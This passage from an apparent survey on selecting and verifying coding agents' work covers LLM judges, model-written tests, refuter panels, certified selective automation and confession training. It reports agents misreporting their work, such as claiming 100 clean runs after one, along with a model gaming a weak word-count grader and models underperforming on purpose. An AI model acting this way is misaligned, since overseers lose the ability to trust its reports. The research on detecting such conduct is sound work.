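The same final stage can also choose among patches from different systems. Ehrlich and colleagues pooled their own patches with those of the four top entries on the leaderboard. The patches their selector chose solved 66.2% of issues, compared with 62.8% for the best single entry and 60.9% for a random pick. A perfect pick would have solved 80.8%, so the selector closed only 27% of the gap between random and perfect selection.

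A 2026 successor, *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* by Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, gets much closer to a perfect pick on the same benchmark. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, made eight attempts at each issue. One attempt solved 67.0% of issues, the selected attempt solved 76.4%, and a perfect pick would have solved 79.0%. Selection therefore recovered 78% of the possible gain, although the 67.0% comes from a separate run. A version with slightly less judging solved 76.2% at $1.10 per issue.

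In this selector, models first accept or reject each patch and then compare the remaining patches in pairs, without relying on a vote by tests. With attempts by another model, Qwen3.6-27B, recovery was only 24%, and it rose to 40% when the judge could also consult the repository. A good result with one pool of attempts may therefore not carry over to another.

A judge that only reads the patches can do as well as tests written by a model. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on issues that Qwen3-Coder had attempted 16 times each. Picking an attempt at random solved 39.6% of issues, picking with tests written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 49.0%, and having GPT-5 read the patches and pick solved 50.2%.

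### When the tests are weak

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPatchTest*, measured how well models' tests separate right patches from wrong ones. Each of their 619 tasks has an average of 45 correct and 89 incorrect patches from coding agents. If half of the attempts in a pool are correct, the formula for a judge that picks at random among accepted attempts gives these ceilings on accuracy:

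| Model that wrote the tests | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 88.6% | 50.2% | 81% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.7% | 62.2% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1% | 76.5% | 75% |

These ceilings are well above the 57% to 66% for the judges that only read patches in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, though the two studies used different tasks. They are also optimistic, because they are calculated as if errors were independent, but a bad test makes the same mistake on every attempt. GPT-5.6-sol's tests gave the right verdict on every patch for only 9.2% of tasks.

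In one example, a web server failed to start when a setting listed several network addresses. The test the model wrote failed on the original code and passed with the maintainers' fix, so it looked sound. But it also required an error message when the setting was empty, which the issue never mentioned, so it rejected about half of the correct patches. In best-of-N selection, such a test could eliminate every good attempt and cause a bad one to be selected.

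Tests written by human developers have gaps too. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes how a model can strengthen them by writing plausible but wrong patches that pass the existing tests, then adding tests that reject those patches.

A passing check can also cover less than the agent claims. In one session that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent had to add a dropdown menu for choosing a domain. It updated one form, passed a build and reported that all changes were in place. The build could not detect that other controls on the same page still used plain text boxes.

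*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes agents building proof-checking software under a rule that an agent's evidence about its own work doesn't count. A separate agent rebuilds everything from a clean state and repeats every check before the work is accepted. This would catch agent B in the logout example, which claimed 100 clean runs after doing only one. The rule only works for tasks that can be rerun, which excludes a phone call to a customer, for example.

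### Changing what the judge reads

Withholding the agent's report from the judge adds no expense, but it had no detectable average effect in the large randomized test described earlier. It also hides honest admissions of failure, which might have helped the judge. If the system shows the user the winning attempt's report after selection, the user can still see any failure it admits.

Replacing the report with better information seems more useful. In their main method, Raghavendra and colleagues have an agent explore the repository and write a checklist of about 13 to 26 items before any judging. The items cover matters such as whether the patch meets the issue's requirements and whether it weakens existing tests. A judge then marks each item 0 or 1, and the patch's score is

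S = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where sᵢ is the mark for an item and wᵢ is its weight, from 1 for "nice to have" to 3 for "must have". The judge sees the task, the checklist and the patch, but not the transcript or the report. Unlike the GAIA rubric, the checklist offers no points for sounding definite.

On the Qwen3-Coder attempts, this method solved 54.2% of issues, four percentage points more than the judge without a checklist. It needs no test runs during selection, so it suits projects that are hard to set up. But the checklists can be too prescriptive. For patches that passed the benchmark's tests but scored badly, GPT-5 judged 46% of the failed items to be of little value, for example because they required one particular fix.

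Another approach keeps the agent's claims but links each one to evidence. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a program that records a coding agent's session and turns it into a graph. Conventional code first extracts the messages, commands and outputs. A model then groups them and adds links, such as "produces" between a command and a file or "supports" between a result and a claim. A reviewer can trace the final claim back to the original records.

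In one of the two case studies, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python graph library, and tested it. It then noticed that the function might mishandle missing nodes, fixed that, and ran a second test. The final report mentioned one passing run, while the graph showed which test covered which behaviour. Such detail could expose a claim that goes beyond its evidence.

The paper does not report whether reviewers make fewer mistakes with the graph, which is meant for people, not AI judges. The links can also be wrong, because a model draws them. Yang and colleagues provide better evidence for checking claims against the transcript. Their guided procedure caught most of the unfaithful claims.

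Shortening the record saves money but can remove evidence the judge needs. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) tested how well judges could use condensed records to decide whether agents had broken a policy. On computer-use tasks, a judge scored 0.896 on AUROC with the full transcript, 0.770 with a narrative summary about an eighth as long, and 0.743 with a structured summary. Adding every action that changed something to the structured summary raised the score to 0.855 but made the record almost as long as the full transcript. Much of the missing evidence was in file contents and command outputs, which a judge would also need to catch a false claim about a test.

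### Agents told to refute

Anthropic recommends giving each agent's work to a separate agent that tries to find fault with it. For debugging, it suggests that each theory about a bug "face a panel of verifiers and refuters". The company's article includes no figures for how much this helps, and the company warns that such workflows can use significantly more tokens.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) test a more elaborate version in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*. One model breaks the agent's account into separate claims. Another writes the conditions for success from the task description, without seeing the agent's account or its work, so the agent can't quietly narrow the goal. A critic then looks for cases where the conditions would accept failed work or reject correct work. Other models propose, run and review checks in a copy of the environment the agent left behind. An ordinary program combines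 the results and counts an attempt as unverified if the only evidence of success is in the transcript.

The team tested this on five attempts at each of 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. The choice could matter only on the 36 tasks that had both successful and failed attempts. The system picked a successful attempt on 30 of them. Kwok and colleagues' method, which reads transcripts without running anything, did so on 24 with the same model and on about 28 in its best published configuration.

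The scoring may overstate how well the new system performs. The system gives each attempt one of five verdicts and ranks attempts with the same verdict by how few optional conditions they violate. Attempts can still tie for first, and Sun and colleagues gave the system credit if any of the tied attempts was successful, whereas a user would have to pick one. The paper doesn't report how often this affected the score.

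The six failures had three causes, with two tasks each:

- The system approved a failed attempt after relying on files that the agent itself had left behind.
- It rejected the only successful attempt because it read one phrase of the task too literally.
- It couldn't run the decisive check, so every attempt remained unverified.

A refuter can also be stricter than the benchmark. One task asked for a fast program to find a matrix's largest eigenvalue and the corresponding eigenvector. The winning code passed the benchmark's tests, but the refuter found a matrix for which the code's answer violated the condition stated in the task. The agent had kept the code even though its own stress test had shown a similar failure. Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking, but it may have been carelessness, since the failure occurs only with numbers of extremely different sizes.

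A checker that sends objections to an agent while it works also helped. With the checker, the same agent solved 73 of 87 terminal tasks instead of 63, and 45 of 50 security tasks instead of 37, but runs took about ten times as long. Sun and colleagues did not test whether the agent could have done as well by spending that time on more attempts.

The design of the panel can matter as much as the models on it. *Viva La Vida* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) analyses a system that searched for a proof of an open mathematical problem and required three models to approve any solution. One model approved three claimed solutions that another, GPT, rejected. If the approving model had been the only judge, the system would have announced all three. But in 10 of 12 votes, one member returned an error or an unreadable answer, which the system silently counted as a rejection, so a correct proof would have failed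 those votes too.

Of the 93 intermediate results that the system saved for later use, 24 came from rejected arguments, and it saved them without the objections to those arguments. Later agents could therefore build on work that the judges had already refuted, which is an example of the adaptation problem.

Careful checking of small claims may work better than judging whole solutions. *Danus* (2026) describes a system for mathematical research in which workers submit one claim at a time to a fresh copy of a verifier. It reports almost no false approvals on the problems tested. The few wrongly approved claims either skipped steps or relied on a faulty reference, which the verifier missed because it treats cited work as correct.

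*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), on using agents for economic theory, adds that failing to refute a claim doesn't prove it, since the author and the refuter may share a mistake. Refuters also raise false alarms, which a person has to sort through.

### Letting the judge decide only some cases

A judge can decide the clear cases and leave the rest to people. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, look for the largest share of attempts that a judge can decide while its error rate on them stays below a limit, such as 10%, with 95% confidence. Attempts with very low scores count as failures, those with very high scores as successes, and a person reviews those in between.

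The usual statistical guarantee assumes that attempts are independent. If a judge makes no mistakes on 100 independent attempts, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3%. But the 100 attempts might be ten tries at each of ten tasks, with the judge either right about all ten tries at a task or wrong about all ten. In that case they provide only as much evidence as ten independent attempts, and the limit rises to 26%.

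Real attempts fall between these extremes. If there are n attempts in total, m for each task, and the correlation between outcomes at the same task is ρ, the number of independent attempts they are worth is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

In one of the team's datasets, 520 attempts at 13 terminal tasks gave about as much information as 30 independent attempts, because attempts at the same task had a correlation of 0.43. In another, the usual method certified a judge to decide 98% of web attempts with an error rate of at most 20%. When the team repeatedly resampled the tasks, the error rate exceeded that limit in 17.5% of the samples, more than three times the 5% the method is supposed to allow.

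One remedy resamples whole tasks when setting the cutoff and accepts a cutoff only if the error rate stays within the limit in nearly all of the samples. In simulations where the true error rate was known, it exceeded the limit in at most 1% of trials, even with only 20 tasks.

With a 10% error limit, a small judge the team trained could decide 30% of customer-service attempts and 59% of attempts on live websites. At six minutes per review, that would save about 30 hours of human work per thousand customer-service attempts and 59 hours per thousand web attempts. GPT-5.6-sol could decide 70% of the web attempts but none of the customer-service ones. No judge could decide any of the code repairs in the main set, because hidden tests determined the outcome and their results never appeared in the transcript.

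Those decisions were all rejections. The team could seldom certify a judge to approve attempts, so the method can remove attempts from a pool but can rarely confirm that the selected one succeeded. Its error limit is also an average over all the attempts the judge decides, while best-of-N selection picks the highest-scoring attempt, where the optimizer's curse applies. If agents learn to please the judge, or a developer switches to a new model, someone has to label new attempts and set the cutoff again.

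### Rewarding admissions of failure

The remedies described so far take agents' reports as given. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) instead describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output, a "confession", after its main answer. In the confession, the model lists what the answer should have achieved, says whether it did, and notes any doubts. A separate grader rewards the confession only for honesty. Its contents don't affect the reward for the main answer, so a model can earn reward for admitting that it cheated and still keep what it gained by cheating.

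According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers added this step in 25% of training.

In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model misbehaved without confessing 4.4% of the time on average. OpenAI's definition seems to make this a share of all runs, not just the runs with misbehaviour. If the model misbehaved in half of the runs, for example, it failed to confess in about 9% of those.

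OpenAI also trained a model with a weak grader that was bad at counting words. When asked for sentences of 12 and 18 words, the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length. Its confessions still became more accurate, and by the end of training it admitted nearly all of its failures. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that the confessions improved because an honest one is easy to write and easy to check. If a lie would fool the grader half the time, honesty still earns more reward as long as the grader accepts honest confessions more than half the time.

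Their follow-up compared a model's confessions before and after a newer training run. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say plainly that it had failed an objective. Results seemed to get worse on one test, where the model had a reason to underperform on purpose. In most of the apparent failures to confess on that test, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say why.

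Confessions have two limits in best-of-N selection. Most unconfessed failures occurred when the model was confused or didn't realise it had made a mistake, and an agent that wrongly believes its fix works will falsely report success for the same reason. The incentive to confess honestly also depends on keeping confessions separate from task rewards. If a judge uses confessions to reject attempts and developers then train on the winners, training again penalises admitting failure.

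*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes another design, in which the honest reporter is an add-on that is switched off while the main model works. Training the reporter therefore can't change how the main model does the task, but it also can't make the main model's own reports more honest.

When training doesn't reward honesty, how often a model admits failure can depend on chance. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) used examples to teach a small model to admit failure, then trained it in 20 separate runs on arithmetic puzzles, rewarding only correct answers. The resulting models solved 34% to 49% of the puzzles. They admitted 26% to 90% of their failures and explicitly claimed success in 9% to 28% of them.

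On average, admissions fell only from 68% to 63%. Rewarding success in this experiment didn't push every model towards overstatement, but it left honesty poorly controlled. Penalising drift from the original model's behaviour on failed attempts made the results much more consistent. The penalty reduced task performance in models with 1.5 billion parameters, while models with 7 billion improved slightly.

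*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* found that a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6, still overclaimed. This doesn't show that confessions fail when a developer uses them at full scale, because OpenAI had presented the method as a proof of concept.

### Research reports and other work without tests

Software can check some of what an agent says about its work, even though no test can establish that a research report is correct. If an agent claims to have read 240 files, a program can search the transcript for text from each one, as OverclaimBench does. This check takes little compute and doesn't depend on a judge's opinion, but it can't show whether the agent understood the files.

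A model can also compare each factual claim with its source. Chen, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability*, tested this on 2,335 claims that other researchers had labelled. An agent classified the relation between claim and evidence correctly 68% of the time, compared with 38% for the best simpler method. It flagged 89% of the claims with missing, mixed or contrary evidence, but also 33% of the well-supported ones.

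False alarms would make up a larger share of the flags in a report with fewer problems. In the test set, 61% of claims had problems, so about four in five flags were justified. If only 10% of a report's claims had problems, and problem claims and sound claims were flagged at the same rates as in the test, fewer than one in four flags would be justified. A judge that only counted flags could then penalise a long, careful report for containing more claims.

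Anthropic's research tool for Claude Code also has agents try to refute claims from web sources before it writes a report. Anthropic suggests having another agent check the quality of each source, which would address the weakness Danus showed with faulty references. Confession training remains possible because its grader doesn't need to know the right answer. Selective automation can work if experts label enough past attempts, as they did for the live websites.

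Checking claims one by one can't reveal what a report leaves out. Many of the incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench didn't mention the unread files. To catch these omissions, a judge needs a list of what the work should have covered, and someone other than the agent has to write it.
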